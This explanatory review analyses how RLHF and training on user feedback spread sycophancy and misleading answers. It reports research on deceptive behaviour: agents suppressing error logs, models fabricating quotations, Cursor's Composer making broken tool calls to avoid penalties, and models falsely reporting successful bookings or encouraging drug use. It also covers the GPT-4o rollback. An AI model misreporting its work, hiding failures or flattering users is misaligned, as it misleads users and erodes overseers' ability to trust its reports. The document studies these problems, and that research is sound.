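Biologists describe natural selection with an equation of this form, named after George Price. Suppose each type $i$ in a population has a trait value $z_i$ and makes up a share $q_i$ of the population, and that its descendants make up a share $q'_i$ of the next generation. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, defines the fitness of each type as $w_i = q'_i/q_i$, which averages 1, and derives

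$$\Delta \bar{z} = \mathrm{Cov}(w, z) + \mathbb{E}(w\,\Delta z)$$

The first term, selection, is the change in the average trait that occurs because some types leave more descendants than others. The second, transmission, covers any systematic difference between parents and their offspring.

In RLHF, the types are the possible answers to a prompt. An answer's share is $\pi_{\text{base}}(y)$ before training and $\pi_\beta(y)$ afterwards, so its fitness is $e^{\beta r(y)}/Z$. The transmission term is zero because an answer's traits, such as whether it gives a wrong date, don't depend on which policy produces it. That leaves $\mathrm{Cov}(w, g)$, which is Shapira and colleagues' result.

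Price's equation follows from the definitions of its terms, so it holds for any change in shares. Gardner mentions critics who compare it to a footballer's plan to win the next match by scoring more goals than the other team. He replies that the equation defines selection and is not meant to predict it. The substance of Shapira and colleagues' result is in the formula for fitness, which they derive from the training objective. Under this formula, an answer's success depends only on its reward.

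Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, uses the Price equation to describe natural selection, Bayesian updating and the usual methods for training neural networks with one formula. Frank says the formula is a way of dividing change into parts, not an empirical hypothesis. So it gives a good reason to speak of selection in training, but it does not show that training resembles evolution in any other way.

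The parallel does extend to repeated selection. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) describes a standard model of selection over discrete generations that multiplies each option's share by $e$ to the power of its payoff and then rescales the shares. If the rewards stay fixed, four rounds multiply each share by $e^{4r}$, and rescaling then gives the trained policy at $\beta = 4$. In this sense, raising the optimization pressure is like running selection for more generations.

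Real training only approximates this, because it adjusts a network's parameters rather than the shares directly. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) compares two update rules for a simple policy. Natural gradient ascent follows the biologists' equation exactly, while ordinary gradient ascent follows a "warped" version that still concentrates probability on the best options but does not preserve the proportions among them.

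The formula also has no equivalent of mutation, because it only reweights answers that the base policy could already give. An answer with zero probability stays at zero. In a real network, where answers share parameters, new behaviour can appear in ways the formula leaves out.

The covariance also can't be used to tell which of an answer's effects training selected for. If persuasive wrong answers were also longer, long answers would become more common too, even if raters didn't care about length. The formula gives the same result whether the persuasive answers got their 1.5 by misleading raters or through some other quality.

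### Selection without learning

A reward model can also select answers without further training of the model that writes them. In best-of-N sampling, that model generates $N$ answers, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score.

With the same three kinds of answer, a persuasive wrong answer wins whenever the draw contains at least one. The probability of this is $1 - 0.9^N$, or 34% for $N = 4$ and 81% for $N = 16$. A correct answer wins when the draw contains at least one correct answer and no persuasive wrong ones. The probability of this is $0.9^N - 0.4^N$, which is 50% for one answer, 66.5% for three, 63% for four and 19% for sixteen. Correctness rises and then falls, as before, but this time the model has not changed. It still produces persuasive wrong answers 10% of the time, and the user sees so many of them only because the software discards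 the other answers.

Shapira and colleagues derive a matching formula for this case:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{best-of-}N}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[g] = N\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{base}}(g,\,U^{N-1})$$

Here $U$ is the answer's rank, the chance that a fresh answer from the base policy scores no higher. The formula assumes no ties, but in the example all answers of the same kind have the same reward. If tiny random differences break the ties, persuasive wrong answers fill the top tenth of the ranking, with $U$ spread evenly from 0.9 to 1, and the formula also gives $1 - 0.9^N$.

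Because best-of-N uses only ranks, it doesn't matter how much raters prefer the persuasive answer. If that answer's reward were 1.01 instead of 1.5, it would still win 81% of the time at $N = 16$. Under the training formula with $\beta = 4$, however, such a small advantage would give persuasive wrong answers a share of only 17%, and 82% of answers would be correct.

### How raters' preferences enter the reward

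Selection of either kind can only amplify a bias that the reward already contains. In RLHF, the reward comes from people's comparisons of answers. The reward model described earlier assumes that the difference between two answers' rewards equals the log-odds that a rater prefers the first to the second. If raters choose one answer over another 60% of the time, its reward is higher by $\log(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$.

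Suppose a user states a false belief, and half of the base policy's answers agree with it while the other half correct it. Raters who see one of each choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time. If raters like all the agreeing answers equally, and all the corrections equally, training multiplies the odds of agreement by $1.5^\beta$. At $\beta = 1$ the model agrees 60% of the time, which matches the raters' preference. At $\beta = 4$ training amplifies that preference, and the model agrees 84% of the time.

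Shapira and colleagues measure rater bias in the general case as the average log-odds that an agreeing answer beats a correcting one. If the reward model can fit the raters' choices exactly, this number equals the average reward of agreeing answers minus that of correcting ones. When it is positive, training under weak optimization pressure makes the model more sycophantic.

This bias favors whatever the user believes, so collecting prompts from people on both sides of an issue would not cancel it out. Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters might have it because agreement can feel more supportive, even to a rater who doesn't share the user's view, or because the rater may have the same misconception as the user. They conjecture that the problem is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, but they do not test this.

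Agreeing answers can win most comparisons with corrections and still get a lower average reward. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers beat corrections 60% of the time, while the other 10% are absurd and win only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54% of all comparisons, but their average reward, measured in log-odds, is $0.9 \times 0.41 + 0.1 \times (-4.60) \approx -0.09$. This lower average makes training favor corrections only when the optimization pressure is very weak. Even at $\beta = 1$, training removes nearly all the absurd answers, and the share of agreeing answers rises from 50% to about 57%.

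The reward model may also fail to fit the raters' choices, because it gives each answer a single number and people's preferences cannot always be represented that way. Shapira and colleagues construct a four-answer example in which the raters' average log-odds favour agreement by 0.32, but the best-fitting rewards favour correction by 0.07. They show that the reward is still biased in the same direction as the raters if the raters' bias is large enough compared with the reward model's errors.

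### When training does not amplify the bias

A trait that an answer either has or lacks becomes more common exactly when the average of $e^{\beta r}$ is higher among answers that have it than among those that don't. Sycophancy therefore does not increase if raters reliably rate corrections higher than agreement and the highest-rated answers are also corrections.

Because the exponential gives so much weight to the highest rewards, a trait can spread at first and then retreat as the optimization pressure grows. In one of the paper's examples, every answer with an undesirable trait gets a reward of 1, while most of the others get 0 and a few get much more than 1. The undesirable trait spreads until those few answers take over. In the three-answer example above, the correct answers spread and then retreat in the same way.

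According to the paper, amplification also almost disappears when the base policy is confident, because the size of the change is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the trait's share before training. This is true for moderate pressure, but a rare trait can still become common under stronger pressure. If persuasive wrong answers made up only 0.1% of the base policy's output, and the hesitant ones made up the difference, their share would be about 1.4% at $\beta = 4$ but 78% at $\beta = 15$.

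### What real reward models prefer

To find out how common such biases are, Shapira and colleagues tested three publicly available reward models, with roughly 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, all trained on human comparisons. They used factual questions in which the user added a wrong suggestion or an objection. For example, one user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise, and says they think so but aren't sure.

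For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when instructed to support the user's view and 64 when instructed to be accurate. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the three reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average reward. The proportion was similar for all three, regardless of size.

So the reward favoured the correction on most prompts. It is also uncertain how much of the preference was for agreement itself. The two instructions may have produced different styles, and the authors did not control for length or warmth, so a reward model that scored encouraging answers higher would have seemed to reward agreement. Some of the prompts are also odd. In one, the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue, and agreeing would hardly reinforce a misconception.

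The authors then checked whether the preference predicts what selection does. They divided the prompts according to which kind of answer the reward model favoured and ran best-of-N with a different language model, which had no instruction to agree or disagree. As $N$ grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others. Since the same reward model sorted the prompts and picked the winners, this is partly what arithmetic would lead one to expect. But the result does show that a preference measured on one model's staged answers carries over to answers that another model gives of its own accord. The authors also compared a model before and after RLHF and found more sycophancy afterwards, as their theory would predict if the reward favoured agreement on balance. (They also derive a penalty on agreement that would cancel the effect.)

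### Raters who see only part of what happened

In all these cases the raters saw the whole answer. When a model works as an agent, running commands and editing files, its users often see only a log or a summary. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what RLHF does when raters judge from partial evidence like this.

In one example, an assistant installs a graphics driver, which is worth 1 point. It may then try to install CUDA, a software package that needs the driver. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The assistant can also turn off error messages during the installation, so that a failure doesn't show in the log. Suppose the user minds a hidden failure slightly more than a visible one, so that it subtracts 6 points.

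The rater sees only the log. If the log mentions the driver but not CUDA, then either the assistant stopped after installing the driver, which is worth 1 point in total, or it tried to install CUDA, failed and hid the failure, which is worth −5. A rater who finds these equally likely will value the log at −2. If the log shows the failure, the rater will value it at its true total of −4. So hiding a failure raises the rating from −4 to −2 but lowers the true value from −4 to −5.

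If the installation works half the time, trying it with errors visible is worth 3.5 points on average, and raters value it correctly. Trying it with errors hidden is worth only 3 points, but raters value it at 4.5. RLHF therefore favours hiding errors, and it did so in the paper's simulation of this case with an artificial rater.

Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, which they define as having both a higher average overestimation error and a higher average rating than a reference policy. The overestimation error is the amount by which the rater's estimate exceeds the true value, or zero if the rater underestimates. Here the reference policy is to try openly, and the overestimation error rises from 0 to 1.5 while the rating rises from 3.5 to 4.5.

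This definition doesn't require the policy to intend anything or to represent what the rater believes. It is also fairly close to a selected-effect account. When the reference policy is truly the best one, a higher rating can't come from better work, so it must come from a change in the raters' errors.

The same reasoning leads to a more general result. A policy's average rating equals its true value, plus the average overestimation, minus the average underestimation. If the policy that RLHF favours has a higher rating than the truly best policy but a lower true value, it must have more overestimation, less underestimation, or both. More overestimation is deceptive inflation. Less underestimation is called overjustification, because the policy gives up real value to make a better impression. The paper proves that at least one of the two must occur whenever RLHF prefers a policy that is not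 truly the best, provided that what happens fully determines what the rater sees.

Making raters more suspicious only partly solves the problem. In the CUDA example, the assistant stops hiding errors once raters believe that a silent log hides a failure more than five times in six. But if the installation works only 10% of the time, the best choice is to stop after the driver, and raters who are 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure will value that choice at −4.4. Attempting the installation with errors visible, and usually failing, gets −2.5. RLHF therefore favours the attempt, even though its only advantage is showing raters that the assistant hid nothing.

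The simple model of the rater assumes fixed beliefs about what silence means, whereas real raters might discover that an assistant suppresses errors and become warier. Lang and colleagues note that if raters knew the policy exactly and reasoned perfectly, their ratings would be right on average, though they consider this unrealistic. They also gave the learning algorithm exact information about what the rater could see and believed. This led to the best policy in three of four test cases, but the assistant still hid its errors in the case with even odds. A successful installation looks the same whether or not error messages were on, so the ratings did not determine how much each kind of success was worth.

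### Grading that rewards guessing

Misleading answers can become common even if graders judge every answer correctly. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, consider tests that give 1 point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know", so a model that doesn't know the answer does best by guessing. When they asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

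Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth grades answers from 1 to 10, and its instructions suggest that an admission of ignorance may score lower than a fair answer containing invented facts. Benchmarks affect models indirectly, by giving developers who want high scores a reason to train models that guess. The incentive is more direct when the training reward comes from a right-or-wrong check and abstaining earns nothing.

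The base model already gives wrong answers because some facts appear too rarely in its training text to learn. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear only once, "Why Language Models Hallucinate" predicts that the base model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training removes many falsehoods, and the paper cites evidence that RLHF reduces common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Its argument is about what happens when the model is unsure.

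Applied to a single question, the reweighting formula would only make the correct date more common, because a wrong date and "I don't know" both get zero reward. Guessing spreads because a model that cannot learn every date separately can still learn a habit that covers many questions. Suppose it guesses half the time and abstains half the time, and 20% of its guesses are right. Guessing then has an average reward of 0.2, and abstaining has 0. If training can only choose between the two habits, guessing rises from 50% to 69% at $\beta = 4$. Correct answers rise from 10% to 14% of all responses, and wrong ones from 40% to 55%.

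Training reinforces the guessing habit because some guesses happen to be right. The grader recognizes each wrong date and gives it no points, so the habit's success doesn't depend on anyone believing something false. On a selected-effect account, the habit's function would be to score points by being right, and misleading users who believe a wrong date would be a side effect. A persuasive wrong answer is different because the rater rewards the wrong answer itself, believing it is correct.

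The two problems also need different solutions. More careful raters would reduce the reward for persuasive errors but not for guessing, which earns points even when graders make no mistakes. To discourage guessing, Kalai and colleagues propose changing how answers are scored. If the model is told that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 9, and no answer scores 0, guessing raises its expected score only when it is more than 90% likely to be right.

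## Does this training make wrong answers more convincing to real people?

The formulas in the previous section show which answers become more common once their rewards are fixed, but not whether people accept more of a model's errors after real training. Wen and colleagues tested this with human judges, and their experiment remains the main evidence. It also has serious problems, which other researchers made public more than a year later.

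Wen and colleagues looked for an effect they call unintended sophistry, or "U-Sophistry", in which a model becomes more convincing when it is wrong, although its developers did not intend this. In many earlier studies of misleading models, researchers produced the behaviour on purpose, for instance by instructing a model to deceive people.

### The two tasks

The first task used QuALITY, a collection of long passages with multiple-choice questions. Wen and colleagues reduced each question to two options, the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one. The model had to pick an option and argue for it. The second task was the programming benchmark described earlier.

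Both models had about 7 billion parameters, which was small even in 2024. The researchers first trained them to imitate example answers, then used reinforcement learning to raise their reward. For programs, the reward came from the two simplest tests. For questions, the researchers tried two reward models. One learned from 8,525 human judgements of arguments about QuALITY questions, made without a time limit. The other learned from 38,716 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a website where users submit a prompt and choose the better of two models' answers.

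Wen and colleagues then hired people to judge 250 questions per task, with answers from before and after the reinforcement learning. For QuALITY, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. For programming, 10 students who knew Python had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. The evaluators didn't know which model had produced an answer, and they earned more for correct judgements. The researchers had also dropped candidates who did badly in a practice round, including some who blindly agreed with the model, so the evaluators were probably more careful than average.

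### What the evaluators accepted

In all three set-ups, people approved more answers after training, while correctness barely changed. The false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that people accepted as correct, rose by 18 to 24 percentage points.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Share of judgements that were wrong | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on QuALITY judgements | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
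| Questions, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the first row, people ended up doing worse than they would have by tossing a coin.

Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rate only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong. This makes the comparison especially clean on QuALITY, where each question had two options, so both versions must have chosen the same wrong answer and only their arguments for it could differ. People who had the passage in front of them were more likely to accept that answer when the trained version argued for it.

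Each rate is based on a fairly small sample, probably about 100 questions. The researchers drew 200 of the 250 questions from cases where both versions were right or both were wrong, and balanced the two groups. The starting model's rate differs between the two question-answering rows, presumably because the set of shared errors differs, but the increases are about four times as large as that gap, which is less than 6 points.

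The error rate rose for 71% of evaluators in the first set-up, 76% in the second and 90% in the third, so a few gullible evaluators don't explain the result. People also put in at least as much effort when checking the trained model's answers. Readers used their full three minutes with both models, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

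As a control, Wen and colleagues also trained models with actual correctness as the reward. Correctness improved, and the false positive rate rose much less. This suggests that the problem came from the imperfect reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself. The control is less informative for QuALITY because it rewarded only the choice of answer, which gave the model no reason to write good explanations. Evaluators often found the explanations unconvincing and said they were unsure. A reward that scored explanations perfectly might still have made the remaining wrong ones more persuasive.

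### How the answers changed

Both versions of the question-answering model made up evidence, but the trained version did so more convincingly. One question asked what would happen if funds were redirected to open-access journals, and both versions wrongly answered that publishers would have more money. The starting model argued in general terms about savings and subscriptions. The trained model produced what looked like quotations from the passage, with named researchers and a gain of $1.7 billion a year to the British economy. An evaluator accepted its answer because the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". Even if the figure had been real, a gain to the economy would not have shown that publishers gained.

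The trained model also contradicted itself less. The starting model sometimes began by defending one option and finished by defending the other, which made its mistakes easy to spot. After training, the model defended one option throughout, and its reasoning errors were subtler.

With programs, the clearest change was in which tests they passed. The starting model's wrong programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, while some of the trained model's wrong programs passed all three to five of the evaluator's tests. On one problem, the trained model's program passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's. The starting model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, but the evaluator could see its mistake.

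The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read. They had more complicated control flow and fewer helper functions, which are small named pieces of code that a reader can check separately. Evaluators who couldn't follow a program tested it instead. Their poor readability helped wrong programs get past evaluators, but that can't be why training favoured such code, because a test gives the same result however unreadable the program is. On a selected-effect account, the poor readability was a side effect of something else.

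### The missing story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) wanted to build on the experiment and started by rerunning its code. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they report what they consider two major bugs in the question-answering task.

First, the reward model never received the passage. It scored an answer using only the question, the two options and the argument, so it couldn't check whether a quotation was real or whether the story supported the answer. People in the earlier study that supplied the QuALITY judgements hadn't seen the whole story either, but they had other help, including a tool that marked which quotations were genuine. The reward model had no such tool, so an invented quotation could score as high as a real one, which would explain the fabricated evidence rather well.

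The second problem is that the policy received only the beginning of each passage. The code cut passages to fit a limit of 482 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), although they average about 5,000. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, check the shortened passages, and it judged that about 86–88% of them lacked enough information to settle the question. GPT-4o isn't a perfect judge of this, but it answered over 90% of the questions correctly when it had the full text.

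When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the resulting policy gave the same letter for about 98% of its answers, A in some runs and B in others. Before training, the model already answered B 88.5% of the time.

The previous section's covariance formula shows that correct answers become more common only if they tend to get higher rewards. A reward model without the story can score correct answers higher only if they happen to sound better, and a policy without the relevant part of the story can't reliably produce them. The reward model could still reward persuasive writing, and the policy could still produce it, so that is what training could improve. Wen and colleagues found that approval rose while correctness stayed flat, which is close to what one would expect from this set-up.

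Wen and colleagues reported, however, that correctness improved when they rewarded it directly. If that control used the same shortened passages, the model must have found some clue to the right answer, perhaps in how the options were worded. The right answer may therefore have been slightly easier for the model to find than the 86–88% suggests.

Chandna and colleagues say the original paper doesn't mention these limitations. A table in its appendix does list the reward model's inputs without the passage. But the table also omits the passage from the policy's inputs, even though the policy received part of it, so a reader could easily have taken the omission for shorthand.

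### Training with the full text

To see what difference this made, Chandna and colleagues gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model, using the Chatbot Arena set-up. They replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 because they needed a model that could handle longer texts. They also had the policy reason before answering instead of afterwards, and changed both models' instructions, including telling the reward model to distrust quotations that didn't match the story.

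Accuracy now rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it went from about 52% to about 50%. The reward rose too. Chandna and colleagues conclude that reward hacking, by which they mean the reward rising while accuracy falls, had disappeared.

This is good evidence that the original result depends on its set-up. With the story available, training made the model much more accurate, and developers seem to have little reason to forgo that gain. But several things changed at once, so Chandna and colleagues ran another test that kept the new model and instructions but restored the shortened passages and the reward model that lacked the story. Accuracy stayed close to chance, as they expected, but reward hacking did not return.

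This last result doesn't fit well with Chandna and colleagues' own explanation. They write that the reward hacking was "entirely due to" the missing text, but here most of the text was missing and they found no reward hacking. The newer model or the new instructions must have been enough to prevent it, at least in the sense of falling accuracy. They didn't test these two changes separately. They point out that the original result looks fragile either way, because it vanished after a change of model or fairly small changes to the instructions. That seems right, but it's a different criticism from saying that the missing text caused all the reward hacking.

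Their definition of reward hacking also excludes much of what Wen and colleagues measured. It doesn't count cases where accuracy stays flat while the arguments get more persuasive, which is roughly the pattern in the original human study.

Better accuracy doesn't rule out more convincing errors either. In the three-answer example in the previous section, the model became more accurate at first while its remaining errors became more persuasive. The retrained model still got 28% of questions wrong, and nobody asked people to judge those answers. Suppose, for illustration, that people's false positive rate had risen from 41% to 65% here too. They would have accepted a wrong answer on about 18% of all questions after training, down from 21% before, even though each error had become harder to catch.

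The critique has substantial gaps, because it corrected only one of the three set-ups, didn't repeat the human study and changed several things together. Chandna and colleagues explain that they had a tight academic budget and that each run took eight high-end graphics processors about three days. They argue that a model has to fool the reward model before it can learn to fool people, so their result bears on the human study indirectly. They accept that optimizing for human approval can create incentives to mislead, and that it has done so in deployed systems trained on users' feedback. But they dispute whether this experiment shows much about ordinary training on hired raters' judgements.

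### The original authors' reply

When Chandna and colleagues first posted their critique in December 2025, they included a reply from Wen and colleagues, who stand by their claim. Wen and colleagues say the flaws in the reward models were an intrinsic part of the design. They describe the experiment as a "model organism", a system built to have a problem that researchers want to study. They say they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long document. They add that shortening inputs is common in popular training software, and that many companies can't afford to train on long texts.

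The point about busy raters is partly right, since nobody can properly read 5,000 tokens in three minutes and raters in real projects surely skip things. But a hurried rater can still search the passage for a quotation, as the evaluators in the human study could. A reward model without the passage simulates a rater who never looks at it. Simulating busy raters also doesn't explain why the policy, which had to answer the questions, received only a tenth of the text.

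The reply is also hard to reconcile with the paper, which contrasted its "standard, innocuous practices" with a study that used rewards designed for a model to exploit. A reader would not expect a model organism with deliberate flaws from that description.

Each side's account of the flaws fits rather badly with the label it prefers. Chandna and colleagues think the missing text was a bug, yet they say it makes the experiment closer to intended sophistry. If nobody noticed the bug, the misleading answers were about as unintended as they could be. Wen and colleagues say the flaws were deliberate, which makes the experiment more like the studies they wanted to improve on, though they add that they never rewarded or prompted for deception and that intention comes in degrees. I think the label matters less than whether developers are likely to train models under similar conditions, since an unintended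 bug can also be unusual.

### Experiments with nothing hidden

Nobody seems to have repeated the human study with these problems fixed. The closest later experiments use AI judges, so they cost less but don't show how people would react.

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained a small model on school mathematics problems, rewarding answers that the same model, acting as judge, approved. Both saw the whole question, but the judge had no answer key. The judge's approval rate rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. The share of wrong answers that the judge accepted rose from 65% to 91%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, approval did not diverge from accuracy in this way.

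Accuracy was low because Zhou made the model answer in a format that suppressed its reasoning. When the model could reason first, its accuracy started at 76–88%, and approval exceeded accuracy by only 9–13 points after training. The gap was smaller partly because a more accurate model gives a judge fewer wrong answers to approve.

The judge accepted 72% of wrong answers when told to recompute the solution, but only about 1% when it had to commit to its own answer before using the proposed one. So persuasive errors can spread even when a judge is able to find the right answer, because it starts from the proposed answer and finds it plausible.

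*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) reports the same pattern across 12 pairings of small models and judges, again on school mathematics. The judges' approval rose in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded it, but average accuracy on new problems never rose by more than 4 points. In the worst pairing, accuracy fell from 33% to 2% while approval reached 100%. The strongest judge did better, but by the end it still accepted about half of the wrong answers. One of these wrong answers correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

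In Wang's control, rewarding correct answers made the larger model about 5 points more accurate but produced no detectable gain in the smaller one. The smaller model's flat accuracy may therefore reflect the short training rather than the judge.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) describes an earlier experiment that is closer to the original task. It also used QuALITY, but the model had the full story, while an AI judge saw only the quotations the model selected. One version of the model was trained to persuade the judge without an opponent, and another to win debates against a copy of itself. Debate training made the judge 4 points more accurate, while training without an opponent brought no such improvement.

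That result doesn't replicate the rise in false positives, because a judge can accept more right answers and more wrong ones while its overall accuracy stays flat. The researchers also assigned the model the wrong side half the time, so it couldn't earn reward by choosing the truth. But the experiment does suggest that giving the policy the full text isn't enough to make its persuasion informative when the judge can't check the text.

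*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) studied deliberate persuasion on a much larger scale, with 76,977 participants, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Training models to persuade made them up to 51% more persuasive, and the methods that increased persuasion also systematically reduced factual accuracy. This isn't unintended sophistry, because the developers wanted the models to persuade. But it does show that people can be moved more by a model whose claims have become less accurate, which makes Wen and colleagues' finding easier to believe.

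### How much of the original result survives

The human judgements still stand after the critique by Chandna and colleagues, which found nothing wrong with how people evaluated the answers. Those people had the passage, although the reward model did not. Training produced arguments that persuaded more of them to accept the same wrong answers. The training used a reward model in place of people, so the persuasiveness carried over from that model to real readers.

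The programming result is better supported than the question-answering one. Wen and colleagues openly described its reward, and two simple tests resemble what their evaluators did. Chandna and colleagues found that the code cut off the problem description in roughly a third of cases and limited programs to 384 tokens. The token limit might have encouraged the dense, unreadable style, and a model that couldn't see the whole problem would have had trouble solving it. But Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if these faults accounted for most of the effect, and they did not retrain the programming model to check.

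Even so, a developer who can run 34 tests has little reason to reward only two. The programming experiment is a fair model only of work where thorough checking is unavailable or impractical. The question-answering experiment is more extreme, because neither the policy nor the reward model could usually determine what was true.

Both therefore show what selection can do when the reward is only weakly tied to the truth. They don't measure how often this happens in standard RLHF, so the 24-point increase is not an estimate of how much more misleading such training makes chatbots. The real figure could be much smaller where raters can check answers, and it presumably varies widely with the task, the model and how much the raters can see.

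## What happens when a model is trained on its users' approval?

Most chat products let users react to an answer with a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down or an emoji, and developers can train on these reactions as well as on the judgements of hired raters. The reactions are free and come from the people who use the product. But the user who rates an answer is also the person it could mislead.

### How users differ from hired raters

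A rater usually judges somebody else's conversation, follows written guidelines and has no stake in the answer. A user often asks because they don't know the answer or hope to hear that they are right. Users also tend to give feedback before they have acted on what they read. Someone may approve of bad advice about a quarrel and regret it a few days later, but the training data will include only the approval.

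A developer who trains a model on its users' approval also has no answer key. Wen and colleagues knew which answers were wrong, so they could measure how often people accepted them. A thumbs-up from a user who believed a falsehood looks the same as one from a user who got real help. The developer could check some of the answers independently, but can't tell from the feedback which ones need checking.

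*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out another difference between training on raters' approval and training on users' approval. A model generally has no information about the rater who will judge its answer, so training can only favour what works on raters on average. But a user's messages reveal a good deal about that user, so training can favour telling different users different things.

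Users have some advantages over raters, since they know what they wanted and sometimes find out whether the answer worked. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its coding model, Composer, on how users respond to it and releases a new version as often as every five hours. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in this kind of training than in a simulation, because real users are trying to get something done.

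Composer still learned to exploit gaps in the reward. At first, Cursor discarded any example in which the model made an invalid tool call, such as a broken request to read a file or run a command. The model learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the penalty for failing. Later it began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor changed the reward to remove both incentives. Neither behavior required a user to believe anything false, so a model can exploit its users' feedback without misleading them.

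### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of training on users' approval involved GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI released an update to the model over 24 and 25 April 2025, but withdrew it within days because the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's behaviour on too much attention to short-term feedback and described its answers as "overly supportive but disingenuous". In a second account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company added that the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

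According to the second account, OpenAI's reinforcement learning combines several reward signals, including ones for whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

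An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer 1 and a flattering one 0.6, while the user signal scores them 0.5 and 1. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight, the frank answer wins by 0.90 to 0.68. With equal weights, the flattering answer wins by 0.80 to 0.75, even though the scores from each signal haven't changed.

OpenAI had tested the update in several ways before release:

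- Its standard evaluations generally looked good, but none of those it used to decide on releases tracked sycophancy.
- Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style.
- In A/B tests, which give a new version to a small share of users and compare the results, users seemed to like it.

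OpenAI gave the users' reactions more weight than the testers' doubts, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The A/B tests were poorly suited to catching this problem because they measured thumbs-up rates, side-by-side preferences and usage. Training a model on users' approval should raise approval in such a test whether or not the answers have improved.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight, to test for sycophancy before releases, and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests look good. OpenAI did not say in either account that it would stop training on users' reactions.

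These accounts are the best evidence about the cause, but OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish a comparison with a model trained without the new signal. According to the first account, OpenAI already used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to train its models, so the change may have been in how much this feedback counted.

It is also unclear whether the flattery spread because it misled people. Some users presumably believed their ideas were as good as the model said. Others may have enjoyed the praise without believing it, and a thumbs-up doesn't distinguish the two. Shapira and colleagues' covariance result explains why flattery would become more common in both cases.

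### Simulated users who reward harm

Williams and colleagues tested what happens if some users reward harmful answers, using simulated users, since an experiment like this on real people would be costly and possibly unethical. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training. In each round the model talked to users played by a language model, which also predicted the feedback that such users would give, and the researchers then trained the model on that feedback. The experiment covered four kinds of conversation:

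- *Therapy-style chats.* Users say they want to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and reward encouragement. The model learned to encourage them.
- *Bookings.* The user asks for a ticket, but the booking tool returns an error that only the model sees. The model learned to report a successful booking, to cast doubt on the trip, or to carry on as if it had not tried to book.
- *Advice.* Users wonder whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who go ahead have a good experience and rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks.
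- *Politics.* Users ask loaded questions, and the model learned to agree strongly even with extreme views.

The original model gave almost no problematic answers apart from some of the advice, but the harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. Williams and colleagues found the same pattern in Google's Gemma 2 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters.

Only some of this behaviour was rewarded because it misled users. The booking case is the clearest example. Users tended to give negative feedback when the model mentioned the error, and a false report of success was rewarded because they believed it. This meets the functional definitions of deception about as well as anything in this literature, if a simulated user can count as misled. The one-sided advice also worked by changing what users thought they were choosing. But the encouragement in the therapy chats would have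 earned the same reward from a user who knew it was bad advice and wanted to hear it anyway.

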